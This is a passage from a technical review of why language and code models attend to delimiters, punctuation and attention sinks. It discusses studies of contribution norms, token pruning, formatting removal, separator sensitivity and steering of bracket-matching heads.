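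*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) later tested the role of softmax directly in decoders. The team trained small models with about 60 million parameters, excluding vocabulary tables, and counted the heads that gave the first token an average weight above 0.3. With ordinary softmax, 18.2 per cent of heads did so. Replacing softmax with a function that converts each score separately into a number between 0 and 1, without dividing by a total, reduced the share to 0.4 per cent. Restoring the division raised it to 30.2 per cent. In a model with a billion parameters, removing the division reduced the share from 45.1 to 2.5 per cent, while prediction error rose only from 3.07 to 3.10.

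In another experiment, the researchers gave each head an extra key that belonged to no token and had a value vector of zero, so attending to it added nothing to the head's output. This key became the sink in 73.3 per cent of heads, and the first token was no longer a sink in any. When they gave the extra key a value vector of length 20, it was the sink in only 1.5 per cent of heads, and the first token became the sink in 25.9 per cent. These results strongly support the spare-attention explanation for first-token sinks, because the weight moved away from the extra key when attending to it affected the output.

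*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) studies the question mathematically, using tasks in which the model must act only when a trigger is present. The case without a trigger is like the `return` example, where the head's function does not apply.

### Why sinks are useful

A sink may also protect the information in a model's vectors. Each layer mixes information between tokens, and after many layers the vectors can become too similar to tell apart. A head that attends to a sink mixes in almost no information. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, tested this idea in Gemma 7B, an open decoder. They changed one word in a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", and measured how much the change affected the vectors of other tokens. The change had a much larger effect when they removed the marker that opens the text.

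They also found stronger sinks in larger models. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads that gave the opening marker more than 0.8 of their attention on average was 46 per cent in the model with 8 billion parameters and 78 per cent in the model with 405 billion. Gu and colleagues found a clear increase with size in only one of five model families, but their cut-off was 0.3, which 99 per cent of heads in Llama-3 8B already passed, so that measure had almost no room to rise.

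Attention to punctuation can strongly affect a head's output, as one head in Gemma 7B shows. When the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends sharply to it. Otherwise, it attends to the beginning-of-sequence token. Attending to the apostrophe has a large effect because its value vector is the longest, whereas attending to the beginning-of-sequence token has little effect because its value vector is the shortest.

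### Sinks on punctuation and line breaks

In decoders, the attention sink is usually the first token, whatever that token is. Barbero and colleagues trained small models without a fixed opening marker, and the first token of the text became the sink instead. In a Python function, that token could be `def`. It would then rank high when attention is totaled by token type, because of its position.

Gu and colleagues studied only the first token. They noted that other researchers had found sinks on full stops and newlines, and they left the causes to future work.

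More direct evidence comes from diffusion language models, which start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several passes. Like CodeBERT, these models use context on both sides. Rulli, Petruzzi and colleagues examined three of them, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, in *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models* (2025). In LLaDA, 37 per cent of sinks were line-break tokens, another 37 per cent were blanks and 5 per cent were full stops. Line breaks accounted for 18 per cent of sinks in MMaDA and 9 per cent in Dream. Dream's sinks depended more on position than on the type of token.

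Rulli and colleagues suggest that a token's frequency in the training data is one cause. But they do not report how common line breaks were in the text the models generated, so readers cannot tell from the percentages how much more likely a line break is than another token to become a sink.

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, measured the lengths of the value vectors of 10,000 sinks and 10,000 other tokens while two of these models solved maths and programming problems. The sinks' vectors averaged 2.36 in LLaDA and 3.15 in Dream, compared with 7.60 and 7.79 for the other tokens. This fits the spare-attention explanation, although the results do not separate line breaks from blanks.

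The researchers then added a dedicated sink token to smaller diffusion models. Every other token could attend to it, but it could attend only to itself. They compared this with gated attention, which adds learned controls on how much information an attention layer passes on and can suppress sinks in other models. These are the scores on a set of easy science questions, as percentages:

| Model size | Unchanged | With a sink token | With gated attention |
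|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 44.7 | 55.5 | 47.9 |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 65.5 | 68.2 | 53.0 |

The sink token helped at both model sizes, while gated attention helped the smaller model and harmed the larger one. The sink token's benefit suggests that these models need a place to put spare attention weight and perform better when that place is fixed.

### How much a token contributes

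Attention weights alone cannot show whether a bracket is a sink, because the effect of a weight also depends on the vector it multiplies. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, derived a measure that includes both. After a head has added up its weighted value vectors $v_j$, the layer multiplies the sum by an output matrix, $W_O$. Multiplying the sum gives the same result as multiplying each term and then adding, so the output for token *i* splits into one part per token:

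$$y_i = \Big(\sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j\Big) W_O = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x_j) = v_j W_O$$

Here $x_j$ is the vector of token *j* as it enters the layer, and $f(x_j)$ is its transformed vector. The contribution norm is the length of token *j*'s part. Because attention weights are never negative, it equals the weight times the length of the transformed vector:

$$\lVert \alpha_{ij} f(x_j) \rVert = \alpha_{ij}\, \lVert f(x_j) \rVert$$

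The following example uses invented numbers for the attention from `isBug` to the tokens in `isBug(error);`. The transformed vectors have only two entries, so the length of $(a, b)$ is $\sqrt{a^2 + b^2}$.

| Token | Weight | Transformed vector | Length | Contribution norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `isBug` | 0.05 | (1.2, 1.6) | 2.0 | 0.10 |
| `(` | 0.05 | (0.6, 0) | 0.6 | 0.03 |
| `error` | 0.20 | (2.4, 1.8) | 3.0 | 0.60 |
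| `)` | 0.60 | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| `;` | 0.10 | (0, −0.5) | 0.5 | 0.05 |

The closing bracket receives three times the weight of `error` but contributes half as much to the head's output. The output is (0.75, 0.63), of which `error` supplies (0.48, 0.36) and the bracket (0.18, 0.24). CodeSyntax would mark this head wrong, although most of its output comes from the right token.

The contribution norm has limits too. Two long contributions in opposite directions cancel out, yet both have large norms. The norm also measures only what enters the output of one layer, and later layers may make no use of a long vector or depend heavily on a short one.

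### Frequent words in BERT

Kobayashi and colleagues applied the measure to BERT on 992 Wikipedia passages. The special markers, full stops and commas received large attention weights, but their contributions were generally small. For the marker between texts, larger weights tended to come with shorter vectors (rank correlation −0.69), which supports the no-op hypothesis.

The correlation was weaker for full stops and commas (−0.25) and close to zero for all other tokens (−0.06). Spare attention therefore explains less of the weight on punctuation than of the weight on the marker.

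The researchers also ranked words from the most common (rank 1) to the rarest and compared this rank with both measures. Its correlation with the length of the transformed vector was 0.75, so rarer words tended to have longer vectors. Its correlation with attention weight was only 0.06, so in English a token does not receive more weight simply because it is common.

Without the markers, full stops and commas, the correlation between rank and weight rises to 0.28, so rarer words receive somewhat more weight. The markers and punctuation probably hid this trend because they are common and receive large weights. BERT therefore seems to favour a few particular frequent tokens rather than common words in general. This is evidence against frequency alone explaining attention in code models, although the study did not test any.

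In a follow-up study, *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021) found that effects of word frequency vary with model size. They measured how much of a token's new vector comes from other tokens and how much from the token itself. They included the two steps that follow the heads, in which the layer adds the token's old vector to the heads' output and then rescales the result. In BERT-base, other tokens supplied only 18.8 per cent on average, whereas the attention weights alone would suggest 97.1 per cent.

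In BERT-base, common words drew relatively more on other tokens than rare words did. This trend was stronger in BERT-large, but it disappeared or reversed in four smaller versions. The result concerns how much a word receives from its context rather than how much it gives to other words, so it does not directly test the earlier correlation of 0.75. Still, it suggests that findings about word frequency in one model may not hold in another.

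In RoBERTa-base, which has the same design as CodeBERT, the share from other tokens was only 16.2 per cent. Even a large change in a head's weights may therefore make little difference to a token's vector in that layer, which matters for all three explanations.

### Contributions in CodeBERT

Saad and Sharma repeated this kind of analysis on CodeBERT, using 5,000 Java and 5,000 Python samples. The markers that CodeBERT places at the start and end of its input received the highest average attention weights, mostly on the opening marker in layers 2 to 4 and the closing marker in layers 5 to 7. But they contributed less than identifiers and "special symbols", a category that appears to cover brackets and other delimiters. Saad and Sharma conclude that CodeBERT, like BERT, puts weight on the markers when it finds no relevant information in the input.

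The small contributions of CodeBERT's two marker tokens support spare attention as an explanation for why heads attend to them, but not for why heads attend to brackets and semicolons. The markers are in every input and can already absorb spare weight. If heads also used delimiters this way, the delimiters' contributions should be small too, but they were larger than the markers'. However, the published averages combine all heads in a layer, so some heads could still use delimiters as sinks.

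Saad and Sharma also compared contributions with weights on the agreement score, the share of strong links that join tokens with the same parent in the syntax tree. These are the scores of the best head in several layers, for Python:

| Layer | Attention weights | Contribution norms |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54.8 | 83.4 |
| 3 | 34.0 | 27.9 |
| 4 | 38.8 | 76.7 |
| 5 | 34.7 | 63.9 |
| 7 | 27.0 | 26.1 |
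| 12 | 37.4 | 48.1 |

Contributions scored higher than weights in most layers, and 2.6 times as high in the first layer. The text gives contradictory results for layer 10, with contributions ahead 59.5 to 57 in one place and weights ahead 67.8 to 66.6 later on.

A more serious problem with the comparison is that Saad and Sharma rescaled the contributions to run from 0 to 1 before applying the same cut-off of 0.3 that they used for the weights. Suppose a head's largest weight is 0.2 and its largest contribution is 0.5. None of its weights pass the cut-off, but rescaling raises the largest contribution to 1, so every contribution that was above about 0.15 passes. The two scores can therefore be based on very different numbers of links. A fairer test would keep the same number of links from each map, for example the strongest 1,000, and compare how many follow the syntax tree.

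Even with a fair comparison, a higher agreement score would not show that delimiters contribute little, because strong links to brackets can raise that score.

### Boundary finding

The most detailed evidence for boundary finding comes from Bushnaq and colleagues at Goodfire, an AI research company. Their method splits the weight matrices of a small language model into components, so each attention score becomes a sum of smaller scores, one for each pair of a query component and a key component. They can then calculate how much of a head's attention comes from a particular pair.

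One query component in the model's second layer matters on 96.7 per cent of tokens. Together with a key component that is also almost always active, it directs attention to recent tokens. Removing the query component sharply reduced this attention in all the heads where it had been strong.

The same query component also pairs with the key component for brackets, punctuation and newlines, with the strongest effect at longer distances. The query component is active on almost every token, so tokens can attend to an earlier boundary even if they have no special relation to it. Bushnaq and colleagues call this "previous syntax boundary movement", meaning that the heads move information from the last boundary to later tokens.

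In both this pattern and spare attention, a delimiter receives weight from many unrelated tokens, but the two differ in the information the delimiter passes on. Here, the value components most closely associated with the boundary key respond mainly to punctuation and similar tokens, so the heads appear to copy information about the boundary itself. Bushnaq and colleagues traced how the model uses this information in only one example, in which it closes a bracket.

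Given the text `< u , v`, the model assigns a probability of 0.547 to `>` as the next token. To do so, it has to pass information from the opening bracket to `v`. The researchers found this happening in two stages:

1. In the second layer, `v` attends to `<` partly because `<` is recent and partly because it is a boundary. Some of the value components involved respond specifically to angle brackets.
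2. In the third layer, the information that has reached `v` helps to activate a query for opening delimiters. This query matches `<` and brings over more information about the type of bracket.

To test this account, they removed the output of each layer's heads at the position of `v`. Removing it in the second layer reduced the probability of `>` from 0.547 to 0.015. Removing it in the third layer reduced that probability to 0.02 and raised the probability of `)` from 0.079 to 0.279. Without the third layer's attention, the model could thus still predict a closing bracket, but not the correct kind. In the fourth and last layer, removing nearly all of the heads' output lowered the probability of `>` only to 0.498.

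These results show that attention to a delimiter can be essential to a prediction. However, the researchers removed all of the attention output at that position, so it is unclear how much of the effect comes from the boundary component. The opening bracket is also only three tokens before `v`, so attention to recent tokens would reach it anyway. One short example in a small model is also weak evidence of how often larger code models use delimiters this way.

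Inside the bracket pair, the model's top prediction after `u` is `>`, with a probability of 0.119, but it does not predict a closing bracket after the comma. The researchers suggest that the model treats the comma as a sign that the expression is incomplete, which would mean that the comma carries information too.

### Keyword matching

In the first layer, a token's key depends only on the token and its position, so every `else` has nearly the same key, and training can produce a query that matches it. Later layers add context, but according to the 2021 study of BERT, each also preserves most of a token's own information.

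Identifiers are harder to match than delimiters or keywords. The argument of a call may be `error`, `ex` or a name that never appeared in the training data, and the tokenizer may split it into several pieces. To find arguments in general, a query has to match a feature that all arguments share, which earlier layers must first add to the arguments' vectors.

A small example shows how this could make a head inconsistent. Suppose `isBug` and `onError` both produce the query (2, 0), and the keys are as follows:

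| Token | Key | Dot product with the query |
|---|---|---|
| `)` | (2, 1) | 4 |
| `ex` | (3, 0) | 6 |
| `error` | (1, 2) | 2 |

With these invented numbers, the argument scores higher than the bracket in `onError(ex)`, but the bracket scores higher in `isBug(error)`, even though its key is the same in both calls. CuBERT's best head for this relation also attended most to the argument in the first real call and to the bracket in the second. The example shows that an argument key that varies between calls would be enough to cause this error, but not that it did so in CuBERT.

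Bushnaq and colleagues found a clear case in English of attention matching fixed words. One query component responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", but it usually affects the model's output only when the verb follows a word like "it" or "there", as in "it is unusual" or "there is a problem". In "she was", the component may respond just as strongly to the verb, but it usually has little effect because no key matches. It interacts most strongly with two key components, and one of these pairs detects "it" followed by such a verb.

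CuBERT's high score for linking `if` to `else` fits this explanation. The same head's errors in nested code also fit, since `if`, `while` and `else` play similar roles and probably have similar keys.

Keywords can receive little attention overall even if some heads match them very accurately. For example, a query that matches `else` may occur only at `if`, so most tokens would give `else` very little weight. This could explain why `if` and `switch` have low average weights in CodeBERT.

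A fixed token or a fixed position can also become a sink for spare attention. When Gu and colleagues trained models on texts that always had the same token in second or third place, that token became the sink instead of the first one. When they put a random token at the start of every training text, the first position remained the sink.

### What each explanation predicts

The table compares the three explanations with the main findings on code. "Possibly" means that the explanation needs an extra assumption.

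| Finding | Spare attention | Boundary finding | Keyword matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT's markers receive high weights but contribute little | Yes | No | No |
| Special symbols contribute more than the markers | No | Yes | Yes |
| CuBERT's heads find the semicolon at the end of a Java target | Possibly | Yes | Yes |
| CuBERT's best head for calls often picks a bracket instead of the argument | Possibly | Yes | Yes |
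| CuBERT's best head for loops often picks the blank space before the body | Possibly | Yes | Possibly |
| CuBERT's best head for `if` and `else` is usually right | No | Possibly | Yes |
| The same head picks other keywords in nested code | No | Possibly | Yes |

Boundary finding and keyword matching often predict the same result because most delimiters are both boundaries and fixed symbols. The clearest test to separate them would use boundaries without a fixed form, or fixed symbols that are not boundaries. For example, if heads gave semicolons much more attention than equally common dots, keyword matching alone would not explain the difference.

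The spare-attention explanation makes a different prediction about calls. In `isBug(error)`, there is an argument to attend to, so the head's attention should not be spare. The attention could still fall on the bracket if the head fails to match `error`, but then the bracket's contribution should be small. If the contribution is large, the head is using the bracket, perhaps because the bracket's vector already holds information about the argument.

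Saad and Sharma measured contributions by token type in CodeBERT, while Shen and colleagues recorded only attention weights in CuBERT. Measuring contributions for CuBERT's bracket errors on Python calls would test whether the head's output comes from the bracket or mostly from the argument, as in the worked example above.

Which tokens attend to a delimiter can also help explain why it receives weight. If a bracket is a sink for a head that links functions to arguments, it should receive the most weight from tokens that have no arguments, such as `return` or a number. If the head is finding boundaries, the bracket should receive similar weight from almost any later token, at least where boundary finding works as it does in Bushnaq and colleagues' model. CodeSyntax cannot distinguish these patterns because it scores a head only on source tokens that have the relation being tested.

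## What happens when tokens are deleted, silenced or guided

To learn whether a model's answer depends on a bracket, researchers have to change something and see what happens to the answer. Even an exact measure of what the bracket adds to an attention head's output cannot show this. Researchers have deleted tokens from the input, erased them inside the model, swapped one delimiter for another and adjusted the heads. Models often do well on code without its brackets or its line breaks, but most of these tests used tasks that need little syntax or left other boundary marks in place.

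### Pruning symbols from code

Long programs take a lot of time and computation to process, so several teams have looked for tokens that a model can do without. *Diet Code Is Healthy* used attention weights to choose them. In *Natural Is the Best*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) object that these weights depend on the model's design and training data, so a token that seems unimportant in one model may matter in another. They removed one kind of token at a time from Java functions and measured how well CodeBERT and CodeT5 then summarized code and matched functions to English descriptions, a task called code search.

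Symbols, defined as brackets, separators and operators, made up 51.4 per cent of the tokens. Removing them lowered CodeBERT's score on code search by only 2.8 per cent. Removing variables, which made up 15.5 per cent of the tokens, lowered it by 12.5 per cent. Per token, removing variables lowered the score about fifteen times as much as removing symbols. Symbols also mattered least in CodeT5 and in summarization.

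The team's pruning method, SlimCode, therefore treats symbols as the least important tokens. It ranks tokens by type and keeps the most valuable set that fits a length limit. Because it needs no attention weights, it runs 133 times faster than the method in *Diet Code Is Healthy*. It also scored 9.5 per cent higher on code search and 5.2 per cent higher on summarization.

The choice of task helps to explain why symbols seem so dispensable. The Java function `cap`, which limits a number to 9, would lose 13 of its 25 tokens:

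```text
int cap int x if x 9 return 9 else return x
```

A search for a function that caps a number could still find this line, because the name remains. But without the comparison sign, you can't tell whether the function returns 9 for large inputs or for small ones. A model would need that sign to predict the function's output. The result also groups operators, which change what a program does, with brackets and semicolons, so there is no separate figure for delimiters.

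*LEANCODE* (2025) returns to using attention scores to choose which tokens to delete. It often deletes the same tokens as SlimCode, because many of the lowest-scoring tokens are symbols. To compare the two methods, the researchers trained models on complete functions and tested them on functions with 10 to 50 per cent of the tokens removed. SlimCode did worse when more than 30 per cent were removed. The researchers attribute this to its eight levels of importance, which they consider too coarse to distinguish between valuable tokens.

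On code search, models sometimes scored higher with either method than with the complete code. The models accept at most 512 tokens, so deleting symbols from a long function makes room for names that the limit would otherwise cut off. A score can therefore rise even if the deleted symbols were useful.

### Stripping the layout from code

Pan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Cost of Readability*, used a task that depends more on syntax. They asked ten models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-V3, to fill in the missing middle section of each of 1,317 programs in Java, Python, C++ and C#, then ran tests on the code the models wrote.

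In one experiment, researchers removed indentation, line breaks and optional spaces, but only where this left the syntax tree unchanged. One short Java class shrank from 60 tokens to 47. On average, the input code was 24.5 per cent shorter, and the models did about as well as before. DeepSeek-V3 solved 79.1 per cent of the problems with the layout and 80.0 per cent without it.

These scores suggest that models don't need line breaks to find where statements end, but every boundary still had a token to mark it. In Java, C++ and C#, semicolons and brackets marked the boundaries after the researchers removed the line breaks. In Python, where line breaks and indentation are often the only marks, they removed only spaces.

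Even when the input code had its layout removed, the models usually formatted the code they wrote, and their output was only 2.9 per cent shorter than fully formatted code. Asking for unformatted output worked for GPT-4o, which used 27.2 per cent fewer output tokens in Java, C++ and C# without losing accuracy, but Gemini 1.5 often removed spaces or line breaks that the language requires, and its success rate in C++ fell from 67.2 to 11.1 per cent.

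Gemini 1.5's scores also dropped significantly when the researchers removed only one element of the layout, such as the indentation, although removing all of the layout at once had little effect on the models overall. Pan and colleagues describe this as sensitivity to partly formatted code. Code without indentation still contains more information than code with no layout at all, so missing information cannot explain the drop. The scores of Claude 3.7 and GPT-4 varied by less than 1.6 per cent in the same test.

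### Deleting punctuation and function words from English

In English, punctuation seems to hold a surprising amount of information. *LLM-Microscope* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk et al., 2025) trained a model to reconstruct the preceding text from the vectors of a single token. The model did best when that token was a punctuation mark or a word like "the", and worst when it was a noun.

The researchers then deleted such tokens from two tests. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and BABILong hides a few relevant facts in up to 4,000 tokens of unrelated text. With the text intact, the four open models tested, which have 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, averaged 40.3 per cent on MMLU and 38.7 per cent on BABILong. The table gives the average loss in percentage points.

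| Deleted from the text | Loss on MMLU | Loss on BABILong |
|---|---|---|
| Punctuation | 1.1 | 3.9 |
| Articles ("a", "an", "the") | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Common function words | 5.3 | 5.8 |
| Function words and punctuation | 6.2 | 7.1 |
| Only what GPT-4o judged safe to delete | 2.4 | 4.5 |

Punctuation matters less here than the study's emphasis on it suggests. A loss of 1.1 points from 40.3 is 2.7 per cent, about the same as CodeBERT's loss on code search without symbols. The comparison is rough because random guessing already scores 25 per cent on a four-option test. Most of the overall loss comes from function words, many of which carry meaning. For example, replacing "before" with "after" in a question about an event changes the answer.

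To rule out lost meaning as the explanation for lower scores, Razzhigaev and colleagues asked GPT-4o to delete only function words and punctuation that could be removed without changing the text's meaning. Every model still scored lower on both tests. The researchers take this as evidence that language models store context in such "filler" tokens.

A result on BABILong weakens that conclusion. Two of the four models scored lower after the supposedly safe deletions than after the deletion of every function word and punctuation mark. Qwen2.5-1.5B, for example, scored 30.8 per cent after the safe deletions and 32.2 per cent after the complete ones. Deleting fewer tokens should not remove more context. GPT-4o may have changed more than the instructions allowed when it rewrote thousands of tokens, or text with only some of these tokens removed may have been harder for the models to process than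 text with all of them removed, as partly formatted code was for Gemini.

### Lost information and unfamiliar input

Deleting a token can lower a model's score because the model needed that token or because the remaining text looks unlike its training data. Suppose a model scores 80 on complete code and 70 on code without brackets, and training it on code without brackets raises the second score to 78. Then eight of the ten lost points came from unfamiliarity, and at most two came from information that the remaining tokens could not supply.

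This helps explain why the studies of code and English seem to disagree. Wang and colleagues also shortened the training code, which cut training time and gave their models a chance to adapt that the English models didn't have. But a model trained on pruned text may learn to find boundaries from names and word order instead. Its final score then shows how well a model can learn to work without brackets, even if the original model relied on them heavily.

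Still, unfamiliarity cannot explain the whole difference, because the models in the formatting study had no extra training either and performed well without the layout. Websites often remove optional spaces and line breaks from their code to make files smaller, whereas English without its function words is rare outside headlines and notes. Researchers can also use the syntax tree to test exactly whether a deletion in code is safe. English has no equivalent test, so Razzhigaev and colleagues had to use another model to assess deletions.

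### Silencing punctuation inside the model

Another way to test a token is to leave it in the text but erase what the model has computed for it. In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) did this with full stops and question marks in GPT-2 Small, a DeepSeek model and Gemma. They first fine-tuned all three on English logic puzzles. In a typical puzzle, Harry is tall and tall people are round, and the model must judge whether "Harry is round" is true, false or unknown. All three models were right at least 93 per cent of the time.

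The researchers worked on one layer at a time and ran two tests:

- **Necessity:** they set the vectors of the punctuation to zero after that layer and left all the other vectors alone. If accuracy collapses, the punctuation was necessary.
- **Sufficiency:** they kept only the punctuation and set everything else to zero. If accuracy stays high, the punctuation vectors already hold all the information that the later layers need.

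Punctuation was both necessary and sufficient in five of GPT-2's 12 layers and in one of DeepSeek's 24. In Gemma, it was sufficient in three layers but not necessary in any of those three.

Most of the effect in GPT-2 comes from the question mark. In the last five layers, the question mark alone was enough for high accuracy, and erasing it alone made accuracy collapse. Its position may be the reason. The question comes at the end of the puzzle, and a decoder normally produces its answer from the last token. If the question mark is that token, erasing it after the last layer must destroy the answer, as would erasing any other word in the same place. This explanation fits DeepSeek less well, because punctuation was sufficient but not necessary in its last layer.

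Full stops provide better evidence about boundaries because they occur throughout the text. In GPT-2, they were necessary in the first five layers, though not sufficient. The researchers also took the vector for the full stop after "Ben is purple" in one puzzle, substituted it for the one after "Dave is nice" in another, and asked the model whether Ben is purple. If the model answers as though it had read the sentence about Ben, the full stop must have carried that information.

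This swap had its largest effect in GPT-2 at layer 4, where swapping the sentence's words stopped having much effect. In DeepSeek, the share of answers that followed the new sentence rose from about 20 to 60 per cent at layer 4, then fell back to 20. Information about a sentence apparently moves into its full stop in these two models. Gemma showed almost no such effect. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that this may be because it has a longer context window or because it was trained partly on the outputs of a larger model.

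A further result from GPT-2 shows that erasing vectors has the same problem as deleting words. At layer 4, accuracy was low when the researchers erased only the full stops, but high when they erased every token except the question mark. The question mark therefore already held the information the model needed, so lost information cannot explain the low accuracy in the first case. Accuracy gradually fell as the researchers restored more of the other tokens, from one in 15 to four in five. They suggest that the additional tokens "dilute" the question mark. With more tokens to attend to, the model may give the question mark less weight.

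A token can therefore fail a necessity test when the model already has its information elsewhere. The puzzles are in English and the models were specially trained on them, so the layer counts are weak evidence about semicolons in a code model.

### Swapping one delimiter for another

Replacing a delimiter avoids deleting anything. Prompts often include a few solved examples before the real question, and Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, changed only the character that separates them. They tried 30 characters, including the newline, comma, semicolon and question mark. These are some of the results on MMLU, as percentages:

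| Model | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion parameters | 33.7 (`&`) | 52.0 (newline) |
| Llama-3.1, 70 billion parameters | 64.2 (`)`) | 80.2 (`!`) |
| Gemma-2, 9 billion parameters | 30.8 (`?`) | 60.2 (`!`) |
| GPT-4o | 33.0 (`?`) | 78.6 (`@`) |

The extremes exaggerate how much the choice of separator usually matters. GPT-4o scored between 65 and 79 per cent with 27 of the 30 characters. The question mark, its worst separator, is also the character most likely to look like part of a question. On another test, of science questions, Qwen2.5-7B's score varied by less than two points.

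To see why the separator matters, the researchers had Llama-3.1-8B look up a key in a list of examples and return its value. The model answered between 0 and 95 per cent correctly, depending on the separator. Its "attention score" for the correct key, relative to the other keys, was 25 per cent higher with a newline than with a space.

Su and colleagues calculated this value by feature ablation, which removes part of the input and measures how much the output changes, so it is not an attention weight in the usual sense. The answer depended more on the correct key when a newline separated the examples. This is arguably more useful to know than an attention weight, but it does not show which heads changed or whether any head attended to the newline itself.

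The newline's advantage may be due partly to how common it is in training data. In one public dataset used to fine-tune models, it was by far the most common of the separators the researchers counted. But frequency alone does not predict the ranking, since the exclamation mark was best for three of the open models on MMLU, and the newline was slightly below average for GPT-4o.

Telling the model which separator to expect raised the average score in nearly every case. For Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU, the average rose from 49.7 to 63.9 per cent. Because the examples contained the same information, much of the original loss must have come from the model failing to recognize where one example ended and the next began.

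The sensitivity is not universal either. After the researchers fine-tuned a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, on ordinary instructions, its MMLU scores ranged only from 57.0 to 58.1 per cent across all 30 characters.

### Adding boundary markers

If boundary tokens help a model organize a text, adding more of them might improve its answers. In *Think in Sentences*, Liu, Li and Xu (2026) put a special marker after every sentence in a prompt's worked examples so that the model would also use the marker in its own answer. Qwen2-7B improved from 73.9 to 81.7 per cent on school maths problems and from 38.1 to 50.6 per cent on questions that require combining facts from a passage. The much larger DeepSeek-V3 gained only 0.3 and 4 points, respectively.

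An invented tag worked more reliably than a newline or a full stop. The model had rarely or never seen the tag before, so this is further evidence that frequency is not the main reason boundary tokens are useful. The researchers suggest that an ordinary word or punctuation mark is ambiguous because it might be part of the text.

The benefit extended to code. The team fine-tuned Llama3-8B on the same instructions with and without sentence markers, and tested both versions on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems. The model trained with markers solved 62.8 per cent of the problems, and the other solved 56.7 per cent. The model trained with markers also put them into the programs it wrote. The difference in scores is ten problems, so chance could account for part of it.

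Markers also give a model extra tokens to process before it answers, which could help even if they marked nothing. Liu and colleagues compared their model with one that received ten meaningless "pause" tokens instead. The pause version scored slightly higher on both maths tests and on the reading questions, but lower on three tests of knowledge. Extra processing may account for some of the gains, though there is no HumanEval result for the pause version.

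### Strengthening the heads that match brackets

The studies so far changed tokens. Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025), in *Failure by Interference*, changed the heads, using a task in which the model has to close the right number of brackets. A typical prompt ends in `print(str(str(454`, and the correct continuation is `)))`. The models' tokenizers treat up to four closing brackets as a single token, so the model must choose between four possible tokens. Accuracy depended heavily on the number of brackets, as these percentages show:

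| Model | One bracket | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 100 | 100 | 49 | 0 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 100 | 100 | 93 | 0 |
| GPT-2 Large | 100 | 100 | 88 | 0 |
| GPT-2 XL | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama2-7b | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| CodeLlama-7b | 99 | 100 | 98 | 87 |
| Pythia-6.9b | 100 | 100 | 100 | 83 |

The researchers converted each head's output directly into scores for the four possible tokens to see how the head contributed. They did the same for individual neurons in the layers between the attention layers. Most of these components were accurate for only one number of brackets. Of CodeLlama's 1,024 heads, 27 reached 70 per cent accuracy for one number, six for two numbers, and one for all four. That last head was right almost 100 per cent of the time, more often than the model as a whole.

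The model can be wrong even when it contains a reliable head, because it adds up the scores from all its components. Suppose the right answer is `))))`. The reliable head gives `))))` 3 points and `)))` 1 point. The other components together give `))))` 8 points and `)))` 11, so the wrong answer wins by 12 to 11. If the reliable head's output is doubled, the right answer wins by 14 to 13.

The researchers' steering method ranks attention heads by reliability and multiplies the output of the best ones by a number between 1.1 and 2. In GPT-2 XL, strengthening ten heads raised accuracy on three and four brackets from 0 to about 100 per cent. With up to 60 heads strengthened, every model reached about 100 per cent on all four versions of the task, except GPT-2 Small on four brackets. The method used the same heads and multiplier for every version, so it did not simply push the model towards one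 answer.

Strengthening 20 attention heads did little harm to general coding ability. On HumanEval, CodeLlama solved one fewer problem than before, Pythia solved one more and Llama2 solved nine more.

The prompts and the models limit how far these results apply. The prompts all follow one template and differ only in the number of brackets and a three-digit number, so a head that works on one will probably work on the rest. That may be why accuracy jumps from 0 to 100 per cent, and Rai and colleagues acknowledge that the artificial data may exaggerate the benefit. The models are small or several years old.

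CodeLlama's best head attends mainly to `print`, the first function name, while a fairly reliable head in GPT-2 XL attends to a bracket that is still open. An unreliable head in CodeLlama spreads its attention over the prompt, with the largest share on the start-of-text marker, which is a typical attention sink.

CodeLlama is a decoder, so the vector for `print` cannot contain information about the brackets after it, and the text before it follows the same pattern however many brackets there are. Although `print` receives the most attention, its vector therefore cannot indicate how many brackets to close. That information must come from tokens that receive less weight, or from how the head divides its weight among the tokens.

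Strengthening a head that helps with a task can reduce accuracy. In GPT-2 Medium, steering ten reliable heads gave an accuracy of about 100 per cent on four brackets. Strengthening five more heads, which help with the task by processing earlier tokens, reduced accuracy to 4 per cent. In Pythia, steering either of two sets of four heads, with no head in common, raised accuracy to about 100 per cent, so the model has more than one way to match brackets. Deleting one set alone might therefore have little effect.

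### Training heads towards chosen tokens

In *Beyond Self-learned Attention*, Gesi and Ahmed (2024) tried to improve attention during fine-tuning. They first found that CodeBERT's heads gave more weight to identifiers, modifiers and operators when the model filled a gap in Java code correctly than when it filled one incorrectly. Accuracy was as much as 84.6 per cent when attention to the method's signature was high, against 74.8 per cent when it was low. Program length may partly explain this, since each token receives more weight in a short program, and short programs may be easier.

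Their method, SyntaGuid, adds a penalty to the usual training error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \alpha \sum_{\text{guided heads}} \lVert H - P \rVert_F$$

Here $H$ is a head's table of attention weights, and $P$ is a target table with 1 for tokens of a chosen type and 0 for all others. The double bars mean the square root of the summed squared differences between the two tables. The factor $\alpha$ shrinks to 0 during training, so the guidance is strongest at the start.

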